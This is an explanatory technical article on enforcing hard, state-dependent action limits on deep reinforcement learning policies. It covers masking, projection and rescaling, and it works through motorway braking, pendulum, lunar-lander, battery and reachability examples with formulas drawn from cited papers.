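# Hard state-dependent limits on the actions of deep reinforcement learning policies

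## What a hard, state-dependent action limit is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy chooses the actions. A hard, state-dependent action limit is a rule that determines which actions the system may carry out in each situation. It applies at every step, during both training and use. Engineers want these limits in systems such as vehicles, power grids and robots that work beside people, where a single error could do too much harm to allow unrestricted trial and error.

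A car learning to drive on a motorway picks a speed several times a second, and it must never pick one too high for it to brake in time. On an empty road it may pick anything up to the speed limit, say 30 metres per second. Behind a slow lorry, the highest safe speed might be 18 metres per second. This limit depends on the gap and the lorry's speed, so it changes as they do. *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, 2022) describes a very similar car, trained on a simulated three-lane motorway. Its network sets a desired speed and a desired position across the road, and simpler controllers do the steering and accelerating.

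### How the policy learns

The state $s$ is the policy's input, which consists of the car's speed, its offset from the lane centres, and the distances and relative speeds of neighbouring vehicles. The action $a$ is the commanded speed. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward $r$. In the motorway simulator, the reward combines penalties for following too closely, straying from the target speed or the lane centre, not keeping right, and colliding. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state; a deterministic policy returns one action, $a=\mu(s)$.

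Learning aims at the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead rewards influence the policy. By the arithmetic in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 fifteen steps away counts for 0.86 at $\gamma=0.99$, and with steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma=0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 60 metres in that time, which is a short distance to stop in.

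The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The value $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy would take.

Most of the methods in this field are model-free: they estimate these quantities, or the policy, directly from experience and build no model of how the environment responds to an action. A model-free learner can find out that a certain speed is fatal only by trying that speed or one near it, so the knowledge behind a hard limit must come from the designer. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states that hard guarantees need a model that covers everything relevant to safety, and that provably safe methods do not apply where nobody has such a model. The model can be much cruder than the real system, provided it errs on the side of caution.

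Actor-critic methods train two networks together. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, go through the loop for a simulated running robot. The program stores each transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a buffer and repeatedly draws a random batch from it, 256 transitions in their case. The critic, which approximates the Q-function, shifts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take next. The actor, which is the policy itself with parameters $\theta$, then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. For a deterministic policy the direction of that shift is

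$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big],$$

and for a stochastic one it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The deterministic formula uses the slope of the Q-function, so if the critic's value is slightly higher at 21 metres per second than at 20, the update raises the actor's output speed. The stochastic formula doesn't need this slope. It makes a sampled action more probable if the action did better than the policy's average, and less probable if it did worse. Both formulas assume that the action they contain is the one that produced the reward, which can be false if an enforcement step alters actions before they reach the environment.

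Four algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network) has no actor; it learns the Q-function for a finite list of actions and takes the action with the highest value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) applies the stochastic formula to fresh data from the current policy and limits how much each update can change the policy. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) applies the deterministic formula with two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a stochastic policy on reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's actions are.

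### Fixed limits, and where they stop working

Nearly every motor has a maximum torque, so standard software already handles limits of one simple kind. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, call them box constraints: each action component $a_i$ must lie between $-a_i^{\max}$ and $a_i^{\max}$, whatever the others do and whatever the state. The usual device is squashing. The last layer of the network applies the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies the result by the maximum:

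$$a_i=a_i^{\max}\tanh(x_i).$$

In pendulum swing-up, a common test task, the torque must stay between −2 and 2. The function 2 tanh(x) keeps it in that range by converting a raw output of 0.5 to a torque of 0.92 and a raw output of 3 to 1.99. The pendulum environment itself uses a cruder method, clipping, which reduces requested torques of 3.7 and 5 to 2.

Neither device works for the car behind the lorry. Its speed range of 0 to 30 gives $15+15\tanh(x)$, where both fifteens are constants. The network receives the state, so it may well learn to choose lower speeds when a lorry is near, but nothing guarantees that it will. Lowering the constants to suit the worst case would not help either, because the worst case is a standing queue and the car would never move.

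Coupling between action components causes a separate failure, even when the limits never change. Suppose two motors share a power supply, so that $a_1+a_2\le 1$ with neither below zero. A box from 0 to 1 on each motor allows the pair (0.9, 0.9), which overloads the supply. The largest box that fits inside the limit runs from 0 to 0.5 on each motor and excludes half of the permitted combinations, including (0.9, 0.1). With six motors on one supply, the largest box keeps only about 1.5% of them. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) describes the same mismatch in operations research, where decisions often come in whole numbers and shared constraints tie them together. Standard policies choose from a fixed list or a box, but the permitted combinations in these problems form neither, and there are often too many to list.

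### The permitted set

The general object is the permitted set $A(s)$, the set of actions that the designer allows in state $s$. One can write it with inequalities,

$$A(s)=\{a: g_i(s,a)\le 0,\; i=1,\dots,m\},$$

where each function $g_i$ expresses one rule. The car needs only one, $g(s,a)=a-v_{\max}(s)$, apart from the requirement that speed is not negative. When $A(s)$ is an interval, its two ends $a_l(s)$ and $a_u(s)$ are the action bounds. In several dimensions it is often a convex region, and for discrete actions it is a list. The learning problem then becomes

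$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(a|s)=0\ \text{ for all } s \text{ and all } a\notin A(s).$$

De Cooman and colleagues state this condition for intervals, and Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, for sets of any shape. For continuous actions, $\pi$ is a probability density. For a deterministic policy, the condition is $\mu(s)\in A(s)$. The condition can be met only if $A(s)$ contains at least one action in every state the system can reach.

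The formula applies whether or not $A(s)$ is a good set. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the actions that are safe from those that a checking procedure can verify as safe. The verified set is smaller because a sound check never passes a dangerous action but may reject a harmless one. Restricting a policy to a smaller set can lower its return, since the best restricted policy can at most match the best unrestricted one. De Cooman and colleagues saw this in the pendulum task when they set bounds that keep the pendulum away from its right-hand side. The bounded policies finished training with a slightly lower return because the right-hand side is the quicker way up from some starting positions.

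### Penalties and cost budgets

The alternative to a hard limit is to leave the actions unrestricted and penalize bad outcomes. But a policy that faces a collision penalty of, say, 100 may still do best by risking a collision. If tailgating adds 2 to the return, it is worthwhile whenever it raises the probability of a crash by less than 2 percentage points. A penalty of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.02 percentage points but doesn't remove it. Very large penalties can also hurt task performance. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes this problem in methods that tune the penalty weight during training, where small weights tend to give unsafe policies and large ones give policies so cautious that they hardly do the task.

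A policy also learns from a penalty only after incurring it. De Cooman and colleagues compared policies with action bounds to one with only the penalties on the simulated motorway, repeating every run with ten random seeds. The bounded policies never crashed, even at the start of training. The penalty-only policy crashed often early on, and long training did not completely eliminate the crashes. It also ended with a lower reward than the bounded policies. This is consistent with the point about restricted sets, which concerns the best possible policy. Training seldom finds that policy, and here the bounds greatly reduced the search needed.

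A more principled alternative is the constrained Markov decision process. The environment reports a cost $c$ next to the reward, for instance 1 for every unsafe step, and the policy has to keep the expected total within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Wagner and colleagues mention a budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of test tasks. Leaving discounting aside, a policy meets that budget if it completes 39 runs with no unsafe steps and then one with 1,000, an average of 25 per run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety guarantee applies to this expected cost, not to each trajectory. An average is the right thing to limit for battery charge or wear, but clearly not for collisions.

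Researchers have tightened the budget in two ways, but neither sets a hard limit on every executed action. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost at each step, so low costs at some steps cannot offset high costs at others, but it allows violations while the learner explores and bounds only their total size. Wagner and colleagues require that the probability of ever incurring a cost be zero, which they call a hard constraint. They apply this requirement to the finished policy, assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no damage, and do not address safety during exploration.

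Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. Soft constraints are part of the objective and may be violated at any time. Probabilistic guarantees rely on an estimated model and occasionally allow an unsafe action. Hard guarantees hold throughout training and use. Soft methods have the advantage that they need no model and can learn what is dangerous from experience. De Cooman and colleagues regard action bounds as a special case of the constrained Markov decision process, narrow enough that the limit can hold exactly, whereas methods for the general problem usually satisfy their constraints only approximately.

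### Actions, states and two kinds of stability

Software can enforce a limit on actions with certainty, such as "never choose more than 18 metres per second here". Such a limit guarantees a condition on states, such as "never collide", only if the designer has chosen the permitted sets well. For example, a car that always respects a cap of 30 metres per second can still drive into a standing queue. De Cooman and colleagues give another example from a lunar-landing game, where their bounds switch on the main engine when the craft descends too fast and a side engine when it tilts too far. The craft crashed or drifted off much less often than without bounds, but it still crashed sometimes, even though every executed action lay within its bounds. Excluding crashes altogether requires permitted sets that always leave a safe action for the next step, which control theory makes precise with control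 invariant sets.

"Stability" also has two different meanings in this literature. In control theory, it is a property of the system under its controller. *KCRL* (2022) gives the usual definition of an asymptotically stable point, which is that a system at the point stays there and a system that starts close enough converges to it. An upright pendulum that returns to upright after a nudge is stable in this sense. Standard reinforcement learning does not require this kind of stability.

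The other meaning of stability is that the networks' estimates settle down during training. Vernade and colleagues note that the critic's update can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that TD3 and SAC have no guarantee against this. A limit can help with one kind of stability but do little for the other. In the pendulum task, bounds that push the pendulum back towards upright gave higher rewards early in training, but the policies did not converge any sooner. De Cooman and colleagues attribute this to the extra training the policies needed to learn how the bounds affected their outputs.

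### Where enforcement acts

Four methods keep a policy's actions within $A(s)$, each at a different point between the network and the environment. Suppose again that the car is behind the lorry and its permitted speeds are 0 to 18. On an open road, the network's output range of −1 to 1 corresponds to speeds from 0 to 30.

| Method | Point of action | Behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | On every network output, before execution | An output of 0.8, which means 27 on the open road, means 16.2 |
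| Masking | Before the policy chooses | From the list 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 it can no longer pick 24 or 30 |
| Projection | After the choice, on forbidden actions only | A proposed 27 becomes 18, the nearest permitted speed |
| Replacement | After the choice, on forbidden actions only | A proposed 27 becomes a random permitted speed or the command of a fallback controller |

Authors use different names for these methods. Krasowski and colleagues count three methods because they treat rescaling as the continuous form of masking. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) extends rescaling beyond intervals by mapping a fixed set onto the changing set of permitted actions, reaching all of them and no forbidden ones. A shield checks actions against a formal specification and may block them before the policy chooses or replace them afterwards.

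The designer also has to decide whether to treat the correction step as part of the environment or part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this choice for projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the learning algorithm is unchanged and the critic has to learn the effect of the corrections from experience. If it is part of the policy, the gradient passes through the projection.

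## How domain knowledge is turned into limits

All four methods require the designer to supply a set of permitted actions. For a pendulum, a rough idea of which way to push is enough, but a car requires a calculation of braking distances. Some recent methods rely mostly on a neural network or a language model to define the set.

### Rules written by hand

In the pendulum task, the angle $\theta$ is zero when the pendulum points straight up and positive when it leans left. A positive torque turns it to the left. De Cooman and colleagues wrote one set of bounds to steady the pendulum near the top, within about 17 degrees of upright, where $\sin\theta$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If the pendulum is turning left there at a speed above 0.3, the torque must push hard to the right. If it is turning slowly but leans left, the torque must push it back, and the further it leans the harder the push.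 The upper bound is therefore

$$a_u(s)=\begin{cases}-1.9 & \text{near the top, turning left fast}\\ -1.9\,\dfrac{\sin\theta}{0.3} & \text{near the top, leaning left, turning slowly}\\ 2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the lower bound is its mirror image for the right. At a slow lean with $\sin\theta=0.15$, the upper bound is −0.95, so the permitted torques run from −2 to −0.95. Away from the top the full range stays open, and the policy still has to learn how to swing the pendulum up.

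The bounds that keep the pendulum off its right-hand side work in a similar way. In the upper half, the lower bound on the torque rises with the speed $\dot\theta$ at which the pendulum falls to the right:

$$a_l(s)=1.9\left(\frac{2\min(-\dot\theta,\,6)}{6}-1\right).$$

One lower bound is 0 at a speed of 3 and 1.9 at a speed of 6 or more. Another depends on position and should push the pendulum out of the right side. As printed, this second bound seems to have the wrong sign, because far over on the right it comes to −1.9, which is hardly a limit. The trained pendulum still kept away from that side. In the lower half, upper bounds serve the same purpose.

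The lunar lander has two action components, each between −1 and 1. The main engine is off when the first is zero or less, and otherwise runs at $(1+a_1)/2$ of full power. The second fires the left engine above 0.5 and the right engine below −0.5. The rule for the main engine applies when the downward speed $v$ exceeds 0.2 in the simulator's units:

$$a_{l,1}(s)=\begin{cases}0.01 & v>0.2\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad a_{u,1}(s)=1.$$

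A craft that descends too fast must therefore run its main engine at 50.5% power or more. The rule for the side engines applies when the craft tilts by more than 0.2 and is not already turning back at a speed above 0.12:

$$a_{l,2}(s)=\begin{cases}0.51 & \text{tilted left, not turning back}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad a_{u,2}(s)=\begin{cases}-0.51 & \text{tilted right, not turning back}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

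The paper prints −1 in place of the final 1, which must be a misprint. With an upper bound of −1, a level craft would always have to fire its right engine at full power. A craft tilted to the left would have no permitted action, because its lower bound of 0.51 would be above its upper bound.

To write such rules, a designer needs to know which way each action pushes the system and roughly when a push is urgently needed, but not the equations of motion. However, nothing proves that the thresholds are correct. De Cooman and colleagues remark that tighter bounds could reduce the lander's remaining crashes. Rules about the order of events, such as closing one valve before opening another, need the temporal logic that some shields use.

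### Rules derived from physics

The motorway limit starts from an emergency stop. A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $b$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stands still. Suppose the leading vehicle brakes from speed $v_L$, the following car brakes from speed $v_F$ at the same moment and equally hard, and the gap between them is $\Delta x$. Once both have stopped, the gap is

$$\Delta x+\frac{v_L^2}{2b}-\frac{v_F^2}{2b}.$$

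If the follower is the faster of the two, this final gap is the smallest of the whole manoeuvre. If it is the slower, the gap only grows, and the smallest gap is the present one. De Cooman and colleagues require the smaller of the two to exceed a safe distance $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$. Setting the final gap equal to that distance and solving for the follower's speed gives the upper bound:

$$v_u=\sqrt{v_L^2+2b\,(\Delta x-\Delta x_{\text{safe}})}.$$

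If the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second, both vehicles brake at 6 metres per second squared, the gap is 40 metres and the safe gap is 10, the follower's speed limit is $v_u=\sqrt{400+2\cdot 6\cdot 30}=\sqrt{760}$, or about 27.6 metres per second. From these speeds the leader stops in 33.3 metres and the follower in 63.3, so the gap shrinks from 40 metres to 10. With the same braking rate and safe gap, a lorry 18 metres ahead at 15 metres per second gives a limit of about 18 metres per second. The software repeats the calculation for every visible vehicle ahead that overlaps the car's path and keeps the lowest result.

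The calculation assumes that the follower reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the leader. With a reaction time of half a second, the safe speed in the example falls from 27.6 to 24.7 metres per second. A car driving at 27.6 would cover 13.8 metres before braking, more than the whole safety margin. Even with an instant reaction, a car at that speed that could brake at only 5 metres per second squared would need 76 metres to stop but have only 73.3. The formula also limits the commanded speed, which a real car takes time to reach.

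The same criterion determines where on the road the car may go. For each lateral position between the road's edges, the software finds the visible vehicles that overlap it. It applies the criterion to the learning car and each of these vehicles, treating whichever is in front as the leader and the other as the follower. A position is safe if the criterion holds for all of these vehicles. Neighbouring safe positions form intervals, and the action bounds are the ends of the largest safe interval nearest to the car's current position.

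Suppose the car drives at 25 metres per second and another car is 30 metres behind it in the left lane, driving at 30 metres per second. In an emergency stop the gap would shrink to $30+625/12-900/12\approx 7$ metres. This is less than 10 metres, so the interval ends before the left lane. If the other car were 40 metres behind, the final gap would be 17 metres and the lane would be open. De Cooman and colleagues name as a limitation that the method can keep only one interval. When the car could pass an obstacle on either side, the method therefore excludes one of the two routes.

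The designer of such rules must know how hard vehicles brake, what the sensors detect and the worst that other drivers could do, but doesn't need to know how they normally drive. Most systems don't allow such a short derivation, so engineers use reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach, or barrier functions, which restrict the system more tightly as it nears the edge of a safe region.

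### Ratings, charge and other operating limits

Some limits need hardly any derivation because a manufacturer or grid operator has already stated them. A battery can't give out more energy than it holds. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as

$$-\min(d,\,b)\;\le\; a\;\le\;\min(c,\,B-b),$$

where $b$ is the present charge, $B$ the capacity, and $c$ and $d$ the most the battery can take in or give out in one step. Positive actions charge it. A battery that holds 95 units out of 100 and can move 10 per step may do anything from discharging 10 to charging 5. The next charge is simply $b+a$, so it always stays between zero and the capacity.

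Several such limits can apply at once. Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, study a solar plant whose battery has to smooth its output when clouds pass. Grid rules often cap the change in output at 10% of the plant's rated power per minute. The grid receives the solar power minus whatever goes into the battery, so the battery's power $P_{\text{batt}}$ must satisfy

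$$P_{\text{PV}}-P_{\text{grid}}^{\text{prev}}-\Delta P\;\le\;P_{\text{batt}}\;\le\;P_{\text{PV}}-P_{\text{grid}}^{\text{prev}}+\Delta P,$$

where $P_{\text{PV}}$ is the present solar power, $P_{\text{grid}}^{\text{prev}}$ the grid power a minute ago and $\Delta P$ the largest change allowed. The permitted interval is the overlap of this range with the converter's power rating and with what the battery's charge allows.

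For a plant rated at 1,000 kilowatts, $\Delta P$ is 100. If the plant is delivering 800 kilowatts when a cloud cuts the panels' output to 500, the ramp limit gives a range from −400 to −200, so the battery must discharge at between 200 and 400 kilowatts. A converter rated at 250 kilowatts narrows this to between 200 and 250. If 4 kilowatt-hours of usable charge remain and discharging is 90% efficient, the battery can sustain at most 216 kilowatts for the minute, which narrows the range to between 200 and 216. With 3 kilowatt-hours left, it can sustain only 162 kilowatts, and no action satisfies all the limits. Omidi and colleagues treat an empty interval as evidence that the battery is too small for the site. They also calculate the charge limit with the least favourable efficiencies, so that errors make the limit too strict rather than too loose.

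These bounds can be calculated from just the ratings and the latest measurements, without a weather forecast. They guarantee compliance at that step whichever permitted action the controller picks. Omidi and colleagues compared their trained policy with a conventional controller that always picks the battery power nearest to zero in the same interval. At the limit of 10% per minute, on three sets of real solar data, the learned policy needed 8.7 to 10.4% less peak battery power and 47.5 to 62.6% less energy capacity, entirely because it made better choices within the bounds.

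Some operating limits do not depend on the state. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) caps the total power of a simulated two-legged walker with six joint actions by requiring $\lVert a\rVert_2\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the most its battery can deliver. A policy trained without the cap achieved a slightly higher return than the best capped policy, but it almost always exceeded the limit, so a real robot with such a battery could not obtain the extra return.

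### Limits learned from data

For a large list of actions, or a state that consists of camera images, writing rules by hand soon becomes impractical. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, derive masks from data with no rules at all. They score each action by how much it changes what happens next:

$$C(a|s)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s'|s,a)\,\big\|\,P^{\pi}(s'|s)\big).$$

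The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ here measures how much the probability distribution of next states after action $a$ differs from the distribution under the policy's usual mixture of actions. Estimating these distributions directly is hard, so Liu and colleagues train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts which action was taken from the states before and after a step. The score equals the average of $\log\big(P(a|s,s')/\pi(a|s)\big)$ over the next states that $a$ produces, so it is high when the next state makes it easy to tell that $a$ was taken.

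Suppose a policy tries seven actions equally often, and in the current state three lead to different places while four do nothing. The model can always identify the three moves, so each scores $\ln 7\approx1.95$. It can't distinguish the other four from one another, so each scores $\ln(7/4)\approx0.56$. The method then groups actions with similar outcomes and removes those whose share of their group's total score falls below a threshold. The four actions that do nothing each have a quarter of their group's total, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove them all.

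With these masks, PPO learned faster than plain PPO and an earlier masking method in mazes with 64 and 128 actions, and did better on the three Atari games shown. In some grid-world tasks with rare rewards, plain PPO hardly learned, while the masked version began to improve markedly after about 300,000 steps. The designer supplies only data and a threshold. But the mask removes redundant actions whether or not they are safe, so it is unsuitable as a safety limit. For example, it might remove standing still but keep driving into a wall, which would score well because its effect is large and distinctive.

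Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have the designer write the rules and train a neural network only to read the state. In their Sudoku task with images of handwritten digits, the designer writes statements such as "position (1,1) holds a 3" and gives each action a precondition, such as allowing the policy to enter a 3 only if the row and column contain none. The network turns the image into probabilities for these statements, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible combinations, such as two digits in one cell. The software finds the most probable combination, checks every precondition against it and removes the actions that fail. Training the network requires only a signal showing whether each step broke a rule, with no labels for the digits.

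Han and colleagues tested this on 16 puzzles, including Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard. Between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a forbidden move, compared with 14.9% to 100% for plain PPO. Violations were most common early in training, before the network had learned to recognise the state accurately. The preconditions are exact, but if the network mistakes a 3 for a 5, the check runs on the wrong board and can let a forbidden move through.

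### Limits written by language models

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CAMEL*, had a language model write the limits in the form of a short control program. They gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 a description of a simulated robot and asked for a Python function $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s)$ that computes joint torques. The permitted torques, on a scale from −1 to 1, were then those within 0.3 of the function's output:

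$$a_l(s)=\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s)-0.3,\qquad a_u(s)=\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s)+0.3.$$

The programs were poor controllers. The program chosen for the one-legged Hopper earned a return of 408, compared with about 3,245 for a fully trained policy. People had to watch videos of five candidates and pick one, since the return was misleading because a Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000. Bounds around the chosen programs still helped training on Hopper and the four-legged Ant. On Ant, they did nearly as well as bounds around a trained expert. The model never produced a usable gait for the two-legged Walker2d, and the bounds made little difference there. A current language model would probably write better programs.

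CAMEL's bounds only guide early exploration, so better programs would not make them hard limits. CAMEL applies the bounds at every step at first, then less and less often, and drops them completely after a fifth of the training. Even before that, it adds random exploration noise after fitting the action into the bounds, so an executed action can fall outside them.

Little other work uses language models in this way. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) cites only CAMEL as earlier work on masks from language models. In its own method, a language model designs masks and rewards together for tasks with several subtasks that may fail and need repeating. *From Words to Safety* (2025) comes closer to a hard limit. Its method translates spoken safety instructions for a mobile robot into explicit constraints, which a separate filter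 then enforces. A person can read and correct such constraints before the robot moves. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, most methods that take instructions in language either weigh safety against other objectives or leave it out.

### Whether a learned limit is hard

Software can enforce a learned set of permitted actions as strictly as any other, but the learned set may differ from the one the designer intended. Some moves executed under the puzzle masks broke the rules, so those masks are not hard constraints. A low violation rate in tests does not guarantee compliance in untested states. The same doubt applies to projection methods that learn a linear model of how each action affects safety.

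A learned component can still be part of a hard limit if something reliable checks its output. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. The researchers trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. One version of their filter relied on the network's estimate, and it had fewer violations than training without a filter but did not eliminate them. The other version simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop. It had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. That guarantee depends on an accurate simulator, so the designer still has to know how the system behaves, even though the fallback policy and the safety estimate are learned.

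### How tight to make a limit

A very loose limit leaves the learner with almost the same search as before, while a very tight one may rule out the best action. On the motorway, how tight the limit is depends on what the designer counts as the worst case. The formula above assumes that the leader brakes normally. A more cautious designer might allow for a leader that stops instantly, perhaps because it hits something. The $v_L^2$ term then drops out, and the limit in the earlier example falls from 27.6 to 19.0 metres per second, which is slower than the leader. To keep up with traffic at 20 metres per second, the car would need a gap of 43 metres instead of just over 10. In a stream of cars 30 metres apart, it would have to slow to 15.5 metres per second. Whether this is sensible can't be determined from the formula, because it depends on how often leaders stop instantly and how bad the result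 would be.

The share of actions that a limit removes is a poor measure of how much it helps. In a navigation task that Stolz and colleagues tested, the permitted set covered 70% of all actions on average, yet all three of their masking methods learned much faster than PPO without a mask, presumably because the other 30% contained the collisions. They add that tight sets can take so long to compute that the computing time outweighs the saving in training steps. They consider the extra time often acceptable when the set guarantees safety.

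A limit that is too tight can make the task impossible. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it straight up, so it has to swing from side to side first. De Cooman and colleagues therefore left some room for swinging on the forbidden right-hand side, and they note that with stricter bounds the task has no solution. Bounds in the wrong place can also prevent learning. In CAMEL, when Zhao and colleagues replaced the language model's program with random bounds and kept them throughout training, the robot failed to learn. When the random bounds faded out, its final performance was close to that of ordinary training.

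In principle, a safety filter need not reduce long-run reward below that of the best policy that never fails. Oh and colleagues prove this for a filter that overrides an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The proof assumes that training starts inside that set and that the learning algorithm converges, and it gives no rate of convergence. The result is not guaranteed for a smaller safe set, since the best safe route may pass through states that the smaller set leaves out. The largest set is hard to find, however. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their simulated car has more than 40 observations.

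## When limits on single actions keep a whole run safe

A car is driving at 30 metres per second towards a standing queue 60 metres ahead. Its limit forbids only commands that would cause a collision within the next half second. The car would cover only 15 metres in that time, so the limit allows it to keep its speed. But even braking as hard as it can, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable. If it brakes this hard from now on, its commands still pass the check for more than two seconds. After two and a half seconds, the car is 3.75 metres from the queue and moving at 15 metres per second. Every possible command now leads to a collision within half a second, so the permitted set is empty.

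### The condition on the next permitted set

To prevent this, no permitted action may lead to a state that has no permitted actions. Let $S_s$ be the states that meet the safety specification at that moment, such as "no collision". The verified states $K$ are those that also have at least one permitted action:

$$K=\{s\in S_s : A(s)\neq\emptyset\}.$$

Krasowski and colleagues build the requirement into the check itself, so that an action passes only if every state that could follow it is also verified:

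$$a\in A(s)\;\Rightarrow\; s'\in K\ \text{ for every possible next state } s'.$$

If a run starts in $K$ and the system executes only permitted actions, every state of the run is safe. The proof is by induction. The first state is in $K$ by assumption. If the state $s_t$ at step $t$ is in $K$, then $A(s_t)$ contains at least one action, and the system executes one of its actions. By the condition, the next state is also in $K$. Every state of the run is therefore in $K$, which contains only safe states. If the run has a fixed length, its last state must be safe but need not be in $K$, since no action follows it.

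The argument holds whichever permitted action the policy picks. An untrained network is therefore as safe as a trained one, so the learner can explore freely inside the limits.

The condition defines each permitted set in terms of later ones, so a designer can't check it one action at a time. The usual solution is to find $K$ first and then permit exactly the actions that keep the system in it. $K$ is a control invariant set, meaning that from each of its states, some action keeps the system inside. It is robust if this holds for every disturbance within a stated range.

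The motorway braking rule describes such a set. It keeps the eventual gap, the gap left after both vehicles have braked to a stop, at 10 metres or more. While both brake fully, the present gap changes at the rate $v_L-v_F$, and the leader's stopping distance minus the follower's changes at the rate $v_F-v_L$. These changes cancel, so the eventual gap stays constant and full braking always keeps the car in the set. Few systems allow such a short argument, so engineers usually have to compute the set or search for a function that describes it.

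### Set-based reachability

Set-based reachability analysis represents all the states a system might be in as one geometric shape and uses a model to calculate how that shape moves. The designer supplies the model, the range of disturbances, the safe states and the limits of the motors. The analysis produces a control invariant set and often a controller that keeps the system inside it.

A common shape is the zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns give the directions and distances by which the state may deviate from the centre. Krasowski and colleagues computed an invariant set for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and random disturbances, and wrote its boundary as linear inequalities $Cs\le q$. To check an action, they calculate the zonotope of possible next states and test whether

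$$Cc+|CG|\mathbf{1}\le q.$$

The term $|CG|\mathbf{1}$ adds up the worst deviations. Suppose one of the inequalities caps the height at 10 metres, and wind could add 0.3 metres to the predicted height and model error 0.2. An action with a predicted height of 9.2 metres passes, because its worst case is 9.7 metres. An action with a predicted height of 9.6 metres fails, because its worst case is 10.1 metres.

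For most shapes, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of state variables. Linear systems can be very large. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) computes the set of states from which a linear system with 100 state variables can reach a target within 20 steps despite disturbances, in under 15 seconds.

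For the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues first replaced the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation around hovering. They also found that converting zonotopes into inequalities took too much computation for larger systems. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids this conversion by putting the zonotope's centre and directions directly into the filter's constraints. Zonotopes still can't represent every safe region, such as one with a hole in the middle.

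### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle regions of any shape. It treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within time $T$, whatever the controller does.

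The designer supplies the dynamics $\dot x=f(x,u,d)$, the ranges of the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$, and a function $\ell(x)$ that gives the distance to the failure states and is negative inside them. A solver then works backwards in time through the equation

$$\partial_t W+\max_u\min_d\,\nabla W\cdot f(x,u,d)=0,\qquad W(0,x)=\ell(x).$$

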